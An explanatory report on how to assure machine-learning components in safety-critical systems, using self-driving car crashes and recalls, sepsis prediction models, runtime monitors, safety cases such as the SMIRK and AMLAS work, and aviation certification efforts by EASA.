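In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. It discarded her tracking history with each new label, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software detected the danger, with 1.2 seconds left, it delayed braking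 for one second, a delay meant to prevent false alarms. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

The car was travelling at nearly 20 m/s and needed about 40 m to stop if it braked at 5 m/s². It was more than 100 m from her when it first detected her, but only about 24 m away when it recognised the danger. Accuracy on single images would have revealed little, because the sensors did detect something in the road. A test of the whole system with a person crossing mid-block could have exposed all three faults. Piazzoni and colleagues later produced a similar tracking failure in their simulations of Apollo.

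In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then pulled over to the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. In its recall report to NHTSA, Cruise attributed this to its collision-classification software, which had mistaken the impact for a side collision. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a side collision, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car. A hazard analysis of the fallback, unlike more training images of pedestrians, could have produced the missing requirement that the car stay put until it can rule out a trapped person.

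On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a Texas road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. The recall documents, quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), state that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting such water. The recall covered up to 3,791 vehicles. The car had detected the hazard but responded wrongly, so even a perfect score for the water detector would not have ruled out this failure. Engineers could have written the rule "stop before water you cannot cross" in terms of the detector's output, then tested or even proved that the planning software obeys it at every permitted speed.

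| Failure | Perception | Requirement | Response | Evidence most likely to have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Changing labels, lost track | None for crossing mid-block | Braking delayed | Hazard analysis, whole-system tests |
| Cruise, 2023 | Collision misclassified | None for a person under the car | Pulled over | Hazard analysis of the fallback |
| Waymo, 2026 | Water detected | Stopping rule absent or not met | Slowed but did not stop | Tests or proof of the planning software |

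A team could have listed a pedestrian crossing mid-block and a flooded road in advance, since both are ordinary events, although the right test is easier to name in hindsight. The Cruise collision was much less likely, but the general question of what a car should do after hitting someone was not obscure. A local robustness proof for the perception network would not have addressed any of the three cases.

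Some failures do not appear in crash statistics. According to NHTSA, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems in June 2026 because the cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over two faults, one involving closed freeway lanes and the other a failure to stay stopped at police hand signals. California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The crash comparison also excludes freeways, so even a perfect record on city streets would not have been evidence that the cars were safe on freeways.

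### Medical software

Hospitals often learn the true outcome for each patient, so researchers can measure a model's errors as well as accidents. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked a model that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, they measured how often the model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not. The rate was 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% the developer had reported and the 50% expected from random scores. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all stays. It flagged a patient who had not received timely antibiotics in only 7% of all sepsis cases.

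Performance can also drift after a system is successfully introduced. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) found 43% more daily alerts after the pandemic arrived, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The doctors' workload changed without any change to the software. Severe COVID-19 resembles sepsis, so the count alone does not show how many alerts were false.

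*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 60 of 950 authorised devices to 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recall counts are a crude measure of how often a device errs, because a wrong reading that nobody checks never leads to a recall.

### Monitors that run during operation

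Engineers monitor deployed systems to catch problems before they cause harm. A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares each input with the training data, an uncertainty estimate indicates how likely the current output is to be wrong, and a drift test compares a batch of recent inputs with older ones.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can fail badly. One approach trains a second model to estimate how probable an image is and rejects improbable ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) reports that such models, trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than the training photographs. Even a good detector is hard to use when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of those but also rejects 5% of ordinary images, about 98%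 of its alarms are false.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared the leading methods for estimating uncertainty on data made steadily less like the training data. The estimates became less reliable as the shift grew, which is when a driver or doctor most needs them. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks generally worked best. A popular method that needs little computation, rescaling a network's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out data, did well on familiar data but did worse than other methods as the shift grew.

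Drift tests need a batch of inputs, so they can prompt an investigation but are too slow to trigger an emergency stop in a car. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared many of these tests on artificially altered images. The best method ran standard statistical tests on the outputs of an already trained classifier. A detected change may be harmless, and repeated testing produces false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 18 false alarms a year when nothing has changed.

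A monitor often fails on the same inputs as the model because it has the same training data or uses the model's internal values. Suppose a detector has learned to treat a wheelchair user as street furniture. Its internal values then look like those for a bench, so a monitor that uses them does not flag an error. Averaging several networks does not help if they all learned from images without wheelchair users.

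A monitor gains some independence from the network it checks by measuring the surroundings separately. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, propose this for a self-parking car. They work back from hazards to measurable conditions such as fog, light and rain, and feed these into a probability model together with the uncertainty of the network and its data. The system updates its confidence in the obstacle detector as conditions change. Their method can also learn the limits of safe operation from simulated runs, but such limits need review. For fast driving in heavy rain, one learned rule treats visibility below about 2.6 km as inside the limits and better visibility as outside them.

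The three driving failures show that these monitors can address only some kinds of failure. A check for labels that keep changing might have flagged the pedestrian in the Uber crash. In the flood, the car had already detected the water, so a perception monitor would not have helped.

### When the software changes

Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven by many versions of its software. Waymo pools them because smaller groups give less certain results, and notes that studies of older safety features even pool data from different manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the service's record so far, but it is weaker evidence about the next version, which has no record of its own. Koopman therefore wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates.

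Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Texas and Georgia, and Austin's school district counted 20 incidents in one school year, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). The US regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo then recalled 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* limits the fault to software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November. That suggests an update introduced the fault, although it may have existed earlier and gone unnoticed until school buses returned to the roads in August.

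According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents dated from after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the new software was fully deployed. These incidents show that the problem persisted after the fix, but the count does not prove that the rate stayed the same, because the later period was about four times as long and included far more driving.

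The effect of resetting the evidence for each software version depends on the outcome being measured. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). It therefore added about 100 million in the next six months. At that pace, a version that stays in use for 11 weeks, like the software in the school-bus recall, covers about 43 million miles. Human drivers would have about 160 injury crashes over that distance, nine with serious injuries and one fatal. A company of Waymo's size could rebuild its evidence on injuries for each version but not on deaths, and a smaller operator could not rebuild either.

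Engineers can discount the old version's record as a compromise between keeping it in full and discarding it. Suppose the old version had 67 injury crashes in 100 million miles, and the new one has had 12 in its first 10 million. If engineers give the old miles a weight of 20%, they count as 20 million miles with 13.4 crashes. The combined rate is 25.4 crashes in 30 million miles, or 0.85 per million, which falls between the old version's 0.67 and the new one's 1.2. Engineers choose the weight by judging how similar the versions are, and too high a weight can make a new fault harder to detect.

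Conservative Bayesian inference instead requires an argument that the new version is no worse. Developers can support this argument by replaying recorded drives and past failures through both versions and examining every difference. They can also run the new version in the background in cars that the old one controls, then release it to a few cars first. Once the new version would have steered differently, however, a replayed recording no longer shows what other road users would have done. Zipper quotes Waymo's director of safety research, Trent Victor, as saying that every major update undergoes "rigorous testing and readiness review", with both simulation and real driving, so the software behind the school-bus recall had presumably passed such a review.

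When the US Food and Drug Administration authorises a medical device, it can also authorise a plan for future changes to it. The manufacturer states in advance what it may change, how it will test each change and what results are acceptable. This works for foreseeable updates, such as retraining on data from new hospitals. Changes outside the plan generally need a new review.

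## Combining the evidence in a safety case

A carmaker with a robustness proof, a good test record and a runtime monitor still has to decide whether its car is safe enough to sell. Engineers set out the argument for that decision in a safety case. They start from the hazards, because evidence matters only if it helps show how likely or how severe a hazard is.

### Finding the hazards

Suppose engineers are analysing a function that brakes automatically for pedestrians. In failure modes and effects analysis, they ask what happens when each part fails. For example, a broken camera cable leaves the function without images, and a stuck valve could apply the brakes without a command. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both methods suit parts that break, but a network can miss a pedestrian in a dark coat while computing exactly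 what its weights determine. Engineers can list "misses a pedestrian" as a failure mode, but neither method helps them work out when it will happen.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, looks for unsafe control actions instead. Engineers draw a diagram of the controllers, here the driver and the braking function, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive. They then ask when each command could be unsafe. For "brake fully", the answers include:

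- **Not given:** a pedestrian is in the car's path.
- **Given:** the road ahead is clear and another car is following closely.
- **Given too late:** the function waits to rule out a false alarm, as Uber's software did for one second in the Tempe crash.
- **Stopped too soon:** the network loses sight of the pedestrian at close range and the function releases the brakes.

Engineers then work out how each of these could happen, including when every part works as designed. STPA can also reveal conflicts between controllers, such as the function braking hard while the driver swerves around the pedestrian.

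In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). As Borg and colleagues explain, it deals with hazards from a function that works as intended but isn't good enough. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a person lying in the road, and change the function if the risk is unacceptable. They test the hazardous scenarios they know about, then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the car is to meet those that remain. SOTIF includes foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road, but excludes deliberate attacks.

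### From a hazard to a number

To test for the hazard "the car does not brake for a pedestrian", a tester needs a measurable limit on how often the braking function may fail. Suppose society tolerates one such collision per 100 million hours of driving. A pedestrian gets into the car's path once every 1,000 hours, and the driver fails to react in one of every 100 of these encounters. The braking function is then needed once every 100,000 hours, and it may fail in at most one in 1,000 of the encounters where it is needed. If drivers mostly overlook pedestrians in the dark, most of those encounters happen in the dark, so the average failure rate over all encounters would be the wrong figure to test.

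This limit and the timing of an encounter together set a requirement on the network. At 70 km/h, SMIRK's top speed, a car covers 78 m in four seconds. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs 38 m to stop, plus about 2 m that it travels while an image is processed. The network must therefore report a stationary pedestrian before the gap shrinks to 40 m. At ten images a second, it has about 19 images to do this. If one report is enough to trigger full braking, the network may miss the pedestrian in all 19 images in at most one encounter in 1,000.

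The SMIRK team instead took its 93% accuracy target from an example in published guidance and based other limits on earlier research, then checked that its network could meet them. Most of the limits apply to single images. They are measurable, but the team did not derive them from a tolerable collision rate, so a network that meets them may still be too dangerous.

### Drawing the argument

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A goal is a claim that the engineers must support, and a strategy explains how they divide it into smaller goals. They keep dividing until they can support each remaining goal directly with a piece of evidence, which GSN calls a solution. Other symbols mark the context in which a goal applies, such as the operational design domain, and the assumptions that the argument relies on but does not prove.

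The top goal for SMIRK's learned component is that it satisfies its assigned safety requirements within the operational design domain. The strategy divides this goal into one argument about how the team developed the component and another about how it behaves once installed. An explicit assumption is that the assigned requirements are correct. Accepting the whole diagram therefore justifies trusting the component only if the hazard analysis was right, which the safety case for the rest of the car has to establish.

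### The stages of AMLAS

GSN doesn't tell a team which goals a learned component needs. For this, many of SMIRK's arguments follow templates from AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, developed at the University of York. It has six stages, each of which ends with a GSN argument:

1. **Scoping.** The team decides which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet. A conventional backup can reduce what the component has to achieve. SMIRK's team assigned it both hazards, missed pedestrians and ghost braking.
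2. **Safety requirements.** The team translates these duties into terms that apply to a model. For example, "identify pedestrians in their correct position" becomes a rule that the box drawn around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits.
3. **Data management.** The team specifies what makes the data relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, then collects separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
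4. **Model learning.** Developers train the model and check it on the internal test data. SMIRK's developers also chose how confident the network must be before it reports a pedestrian.
5. **Model verification.** The team tests the model on data that had no influence on its development, or proves properties of it.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the model in the complete system and tests whether the system meets its safety requirements.

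A problem in one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. For instance, failed verification may lead to new data or a revised requirement. AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled data before deployment, and it covers only the learned component.

### What SMIRK's safety case contains

AMLAS requires 34 documents, datasets and other items of evidence, and the SMIRK team produced all of them for a function that handles one pedestrian on an empty road. The table shows the main results on the verification data, with and without the second network that rejects unfamiliar images.

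| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The detector alone exceeds the limit on false detections, so the safety case depends on the check. But miss rates differ greatly between pedestrians, which the overall rate does not show. The verification data contain three pedestrian figures: a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. Each appears in about a third of the images, or roughly 31,000 images within 50 m. The check caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 m, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. The miss rate for the construction worker is therefore about 8%, above the 7% limit.

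Borg and colleagues checked the requirements separately only for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and the system passed. The three figures in the development data wore casual or business clothes, which may be why the check treated the construction worker as unfamiliar. Once the system rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so a single error can lead to a long run of misses.

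To test the complete system, the team selected 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations of distance, speed, appearance and other factors, so that every pair of values occurred at least once. It added 13 scenarios with simple shapes such as cones, then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%. SMIRK braked for the pedestrian every time and never braked for a shape. It braked at the first opportunity in all 25 original scenarios, including four with the construction worker.

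The car hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, a woman ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car had barely slowed from 16 m/s when it hit her. These runs still passed because the test only required SMIRK to brake. Even if the 50 pedestrian runs were a random sample of real encounters, they would only show that SMIRK fails to brake in at most about 6% of encounters, which is far above one in 1,000.

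Borg and colleagues warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle. They gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every other object a simple spherical one, and acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. They left interactions with other driver-assistance systems to future work. Some industrial partners feared liability, so the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what, which it accepts weakens the work.

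### Combining a proof, a statistical bound and a safeguard

Unlike SMIRK's safety case, the following fragment for an imaginary car contains a formal proof. Its goal is to meet the limit derived above, which allows the car to hit a stationary pedestrian in at most one in 1,000 encounters where the driver fails to react. The car can be stopped either by a camera network like SMIRK's or by a separate radar monitor that brakes for any large object 40 m ahead.

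| Evidence | What it supports | Assumption that links it to the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about the braking software | If the camera network or the radar reports a pedestrian at least 40 m ahead, the car stops in time | The brakes slow the car by at least 5 m/s² |
| 300 test encounters without a late report from the network | The network reports too late in at most 1% of encounters | The tests are independent and resemble real encounters |
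| Radar monitor as a runtime safeguard, with no failure in 30 test encounters | The monitor reacts too late in at most 10% of encounters | The monitor is no more likely to fail when the network has failed |

The network and the monitor both miss a pedestrian in 1% times 10%, or 0.1%, of encounters only if their misses are independent. Suppose it rains in 2% of encounters. The network misses half the pedestrians in rain and none in dry weather, or 1% overall. The monitor misses half in rain and about 9% in dry weather, or about 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within rainy encounters, both systems fail in a quarter of those encounters, which is 0.5% of all encounters and five times the 0.1% limit.

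This is a common-cause failure, in which one condition defeats several protections at once. Rain can also undermine the proof, because a report at 40 m comes too late if the car brakes less well on a wet road.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that engineers cannot validate the independence of failures well enough to multiply their probabilities. Conventional software has the same problem. In 1986 Knight and Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers each wrote a program to the same specification. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 of a million tests, far more than would be expected if the failures were independent.

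Without evidence about joint failures, the engineers can only claim that the network and monitor both fail in at most 1% of encounters, the lower of their two individual failure limits. Testing the two together in 3,000 realistic encounters with no joint failure would support a limit of 0.1%. If each of the three assumptions has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 15%. The full safety case would also need an argument about ghost braking, which the radar monitor makes more likely because it also brakes for harmless objects.

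### Trusting the network or the system around it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways to justify confidence. One, the trustworthiness perspective, is to seek evidence that the learned component is itself reliable. The other, the dependability perspective, which they favour, is to trust the learned component as little as possible and rely on the architecture around it. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they describe the choice as one between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI".

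Some argue that engineers can depend on a critical system only if they know how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties it needs. Unlike conventional software, a large network cannot meet this standard, and tests alone cannot make up for that. On this view, engineers should treat the network as an untrusted black box and guard it with external checks, arranged so that no single failure causes an accident. If a check doesn't use the network, a proof about that check also remains valid after the network is retrained.

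The best argument for evidence about the learned component is that many guards need perception too. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, point out that any system that interacts with the world needs a model of it, and that a self-driving car builds this model with learned perception. They therefore accept that a guard may use machine learning, provided it differs enough from the network it checks. But someone has to show that the learned guard is reliable. Some tasks have no simple guard. A conventional program that could reliably catch the errors of a network that looks for tumours on X-rays could probably find the tumours itself. Evidence about the component can also reveal problems that tests of the whole system miss, as SMIRK's image-by-image results do for the construction worker.

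The disagreement is largely about whether engineers can build a guard that is simpler than the network and does not share its weaknesses. A radar monitor nearly meets both conditions for avoiding solid obstacles, but it cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a harmless object. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images is a poor guard by this standard because it is another network trained on the same three figures as the detector.

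The evidence a safety case needs also depends on the required failure rate. If a system may fail at most once in a billion hours, testing cannot confirm that rate, so the case has to rely mostly on the system's architecture. A case for pedestrian braking needs evidence from both testing and architecture.

### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Leveson criticized safety cases for this in 2011 and argued that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. The British inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft, which killed 14 people, had already found an example. The aircraft's safety case had missed the serious fire hazard behind the accident, and the inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway".

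One remedy is to include doubts in the safety case. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. Engineers must refute it, change the system or explain why they accept the remaining risk. For SMIRK, a defeater could be that the check for unfamiliar images rejects some kinds of pedestrian. To answer it, the team would have to compare the results for each pedestrian figure and would find the problem with the construction worker. However, a team can fill its case with weak defeaters that it already knows how to refute.

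Independent reviewers can raise doubts that the team has overlooked or would prefer to avoid. SMIRK's evaluation was partly independent, since engineers who had not developed the network ran the final tests. But everyone who inspected SMIRK's requirements came from an organisation in the project, so the journal's reviewers provided most of the outside scrutiny of the safety case.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a more rigorous kind of safety case, and later work on the approach makes defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, a central part of it. Each step of the argument should be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. Suppose the smaller claims are that the network reports every pedestrian at least 40 m ahead and that the software then brakes fully. The car might still not stop in time if the road is wet.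 To make the step deductive, engineers must add a claim about braking performance and find evidence for it. Moving from evidence to a claim, for example from 300 tests to all future encounters, always leaves some uncertainty. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) describes standard argument blocks, identified from real safety cases, that help separate such inductive steps from deductive ones.

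Assurance 2.0 also considers how well a piece of evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. SMIRK's system tests do this poorly for the claim that it reliably detects construction workers. SMIRK braked in all four scenarios with the worker, even though it missed about 8% of the close-range images of the same figure. Four successful runs were likely whether or not its detection was reliable.

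Bloomfield and Rushby expect that greater rigour will support innovation by making assurance part of the design process. But deductive steps can require additional evidence, which may make a safety case harder for a small team to complete.

### Keeping a case up to date

A safety case can become outdated when the system or its surroundings change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a supplier may even update a model outside the system owner's control. Updating a case by hand is slow and prone to error, so researchers are trying to link the argument directly to its evidence.

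In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) did this for a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. The robot slows down when radiation exceeds one threshold and stops to await retrieval above a higher one. They check the control logic with RoboChart and calculate the probabilities of different outcomes with PRISM. When a property or result in PRISM changes, their software automatically regenerates the corresponding part of the GSN argument, but engineers still have to link changes from RoboChart by hand.

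The team also plans monitors that reopen a goal if an assumption fails during operation, and an analysis that sorts goals into valid, invalid and uncertain after an update. So far it has implemented only the part used during design. Regenerating the argument keeps it consistent with the latest formal checks, but engineers must still judge whether the model matches the real robot and whether a change has introduced a new hazard. For a pedestrian detector, they would also need to repeat tests and decide whether the old test data still represent the roads where the car drives.

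New kinds of driving system may also need new arguments. Vision-language-action (VLA) models take camera images and written instructions, and produce driving actions and explanations. A passenger might tell a car with such a model to reverse when someone is standing behind it. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) propose one GSN template for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and another for arguing that it accepts safe ones. The car needs both arguments, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first but be useless. To fill in the templates, they extended the usual hazard analysis to include the expected results of safe instructions.

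The case study applies the method to SimLingo, a model that drives in a simulator using a camera, and considers nine situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing. The templates help engineers identify what they must show, but engineers still need evidence for each goal. This evidence is hard to gather because people can phrase the same dangerous instruction in too many ways to list, and whether an instruction is dangerous depends on what is around the car. If SimLingo's camera or network misses a pedestrian, the model may both accept an instruction to drive towards that person and fail to brake. Engineers therefore cannot count its ability to reject instructions as an independent safeguard against its own perception errors.

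## Standards and certification projects

An aircraft maker must convince a certification authority that its aircraft are safe enough to fly. The authority judges the evidence against published standards, most of which assume that people wrote the software by hand. Standards for learned components are still incomplete, so the best indication of what an authority might accept comes from projects in which regulators and companies worked through an example together.

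### Why the usual aviation process fails for weights

Aviation authorities accept DO-178C as the normal way to assure airborne software. It grades software by the effect of its failure, from level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where failure has no effect on safety. At the higher levels, engineers trace requirements to code and back, and measure how much of the code their requirement-based tests exercise. If a programmer leaves a maintenance command in the flap-control program, either check would expose it, because no requirement justifies those lines and no requirement-based test runs them.

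Training can introduce an unwanted function into a neural network by changing its weights while the code stays the same, so the function has no lines of code of its own. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023), an engineer at Collins Aerospace, therefore calls the traceability objectives irrelevant to learned models. Cofer adds that full structural coverage of a network does not reveal unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient data.

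Cofer proposed starting with two kinds of network. At level D, where a failure has only minor effects, engineers can treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements, much as they do with conventional software at that level. For more critical functions, the network should have only a few sensor inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum, so that engineers can rule out unintended behaviour by proof or by very dense testing. Trying 100 values for each of three inputs takes a million tests, but doing the same for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels would take 10<sup>6,144</sup>. Cofer judged that complex networks, such as those used for vision, could not yet meet the objectives for critical functions.

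### Learning assurance step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, set out a replacement called learning assurance in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024. It adds steps for data and training to the usual V-model, which gives its diagram the shape of a W. For a network that estimates how long a bearing will last, the steps would be as follows:

1. **Requirements.** Engineers derive the network's requirements from those of the system and define its operational design domain, such as the range of loads and speeds.
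2. **Data management.** They collect and label data, check that the data are complete and representative of that domain, and set some aside for testing.
3. **Learning process management.** They choose the type of network, the training method and the measures of performance.
4. **Training.** They train the network and tune it on validation data.
5. **Learning process verification.** They evaluate the trained network on the test data and examine how it responds to changed inputs.
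6. **Implementation.** They turn the trained network into software for the aircraft's computer.
7. **Verification and integration of the implemented model.** They show that the conversion preserved the network's properties and that the software works on the target hardware.
8. **Independent verification of data and learning.** Someone else checks that the team carried out the data and training steps properly.
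9. **Requirements verification.** Engineers test the finished component against the requirements from the first step.

The fifth step has to serve much of the purpose that traceability serves for conventional code. Cofer divides the search for unintended behaviour into generalisation, which concerns new inputs inside the operational design domain but between the training examples; stability, which concerns small changes around a training example; and robustness, which concerns inputs near the edge of the domain. Verification researchers use "local robustness" for something closer to Cofer's stability, so a proof of local robustness may not meet an objective for robustness in Cofer's sense.

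EASA investigated how to meet such objectives in joint projects with industry. It worked first with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based systems for aircraft. The two published a report on design assurance for neural networks in March 2020 and carried out a second project from July 2020 to May 2021. A later project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), involved Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* describes the project's aim as recommending methods and tools for the requirements on learned components. The project addressed generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness, areas where the concept paper had set objectives but applicants still needed practical ways to show that a network met them.

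### The Collins Aerospace project

EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a deep neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so a wrong estimate does not directly affect an aircraft in flight. They published their report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), in April 2023.

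They examined the quality of the data and the network's stability, robustness and monotonicity. Monotonicity here means roughly that signs of greater wear must not lengthen the estimate. Collins Aerospace also submitted the network to the yearly verification competition. Ladner and colleagues describe robustness properties that let 2 to 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40%, and monotonicity properties with shifts of 5% to 20%. Each property holds only around a given input.

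Ideally, an engineer would know that signs of wear never increase the estimate of a bearing's remaining life anywhere in the operational design domain. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) replaced such global properties with local ones at the points of the test dataset. They combined a method that bounds the network's outputs with simulations that search for violations, and concluded that the approach was applicable to the bearing network. They left it to future work to show that the local properties can substitute for the global one and to bound the error this introduces.

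That gap can be very large. Suppose a network has 16 inputs and each proof covers a fifth of each input's range. One proof covers 0.2<sup>16</sup>, or about seven trillionths, of all possible input combinations, and a million proofs cover at most seven millionths. Real sensor readings occupy only a small part of that space, so the proofs may cover a much larger share of actual use. Someone still has to demonstrate that they do.

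EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of its key certification objectives. It also reported that the tools need further development before engineers can use them widely, especially for models with many inputs. The project demonstrated the methods on a maintenance aid and did not lead to approval of a flight-critical network.

Formal analysis can still find defects that matter in flight. Cofer describes the formal verification of a Boeing network that plans how to avoid other aircraft. Verification showed that the aircraft always turns away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. It also showed that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance, behavior the engineers had not intended.

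A counterexample matters only if it can occur in service. Engineers commonly describe the operational design domain by the lowest and highest recorded value of each input. Liu points out in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that this ignores relationships between inputs. For example, a network might receive altitude and air pressure, with training data from sea level to 10,000 m. In a standard atmosphere, pressure falls from 1,013 to 265 hectopascals over that range and is about 540 at 5,000 m. The separate ranges would allow any pressure from 265 to 1,013 hectopascals at 5,000 m, so a verifier could report a violation at a combination that never occurs.

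Liu proposes using the convex hull of the data, which contains every weighted average of the recorded inputs. In the example, the hull includes only pressures from 540 to about 639 at 5,000 m. Leading verifiers can handle such hulls directly. This smaller set excludes many impossible inputs, but it can also exclude a rare real input missing from the data, which the proof then does not cover.

### The state of aviation rules

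EASA published its first proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. EASA plans a second proposal that will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

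EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, where a person may have little or no chance to intervene. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people can trust a system too much or too little.

The aviation industry is writing its own standard, ED-324/ARP6983, through the European body EUROCAE and the engineering organisation SAE International. Its main steps resemble EASA's. The draft covers models that learn from labelled data and stay fixed in service. EUROCAE once planned to publish it by the end of 2025, but in August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due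 in mid-2027.

Companies do not have to wait for all of these documents, but without them they must agree with the authority case by case on what evidence is acceptable. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun as a likely first application, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

### Standards for cars

Car standards are mostly voluntary. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority approves a pedestrian detector before it goes on sale. ISO 26262 covers cases where a learned component malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers cases where it works as designed but not well enough.

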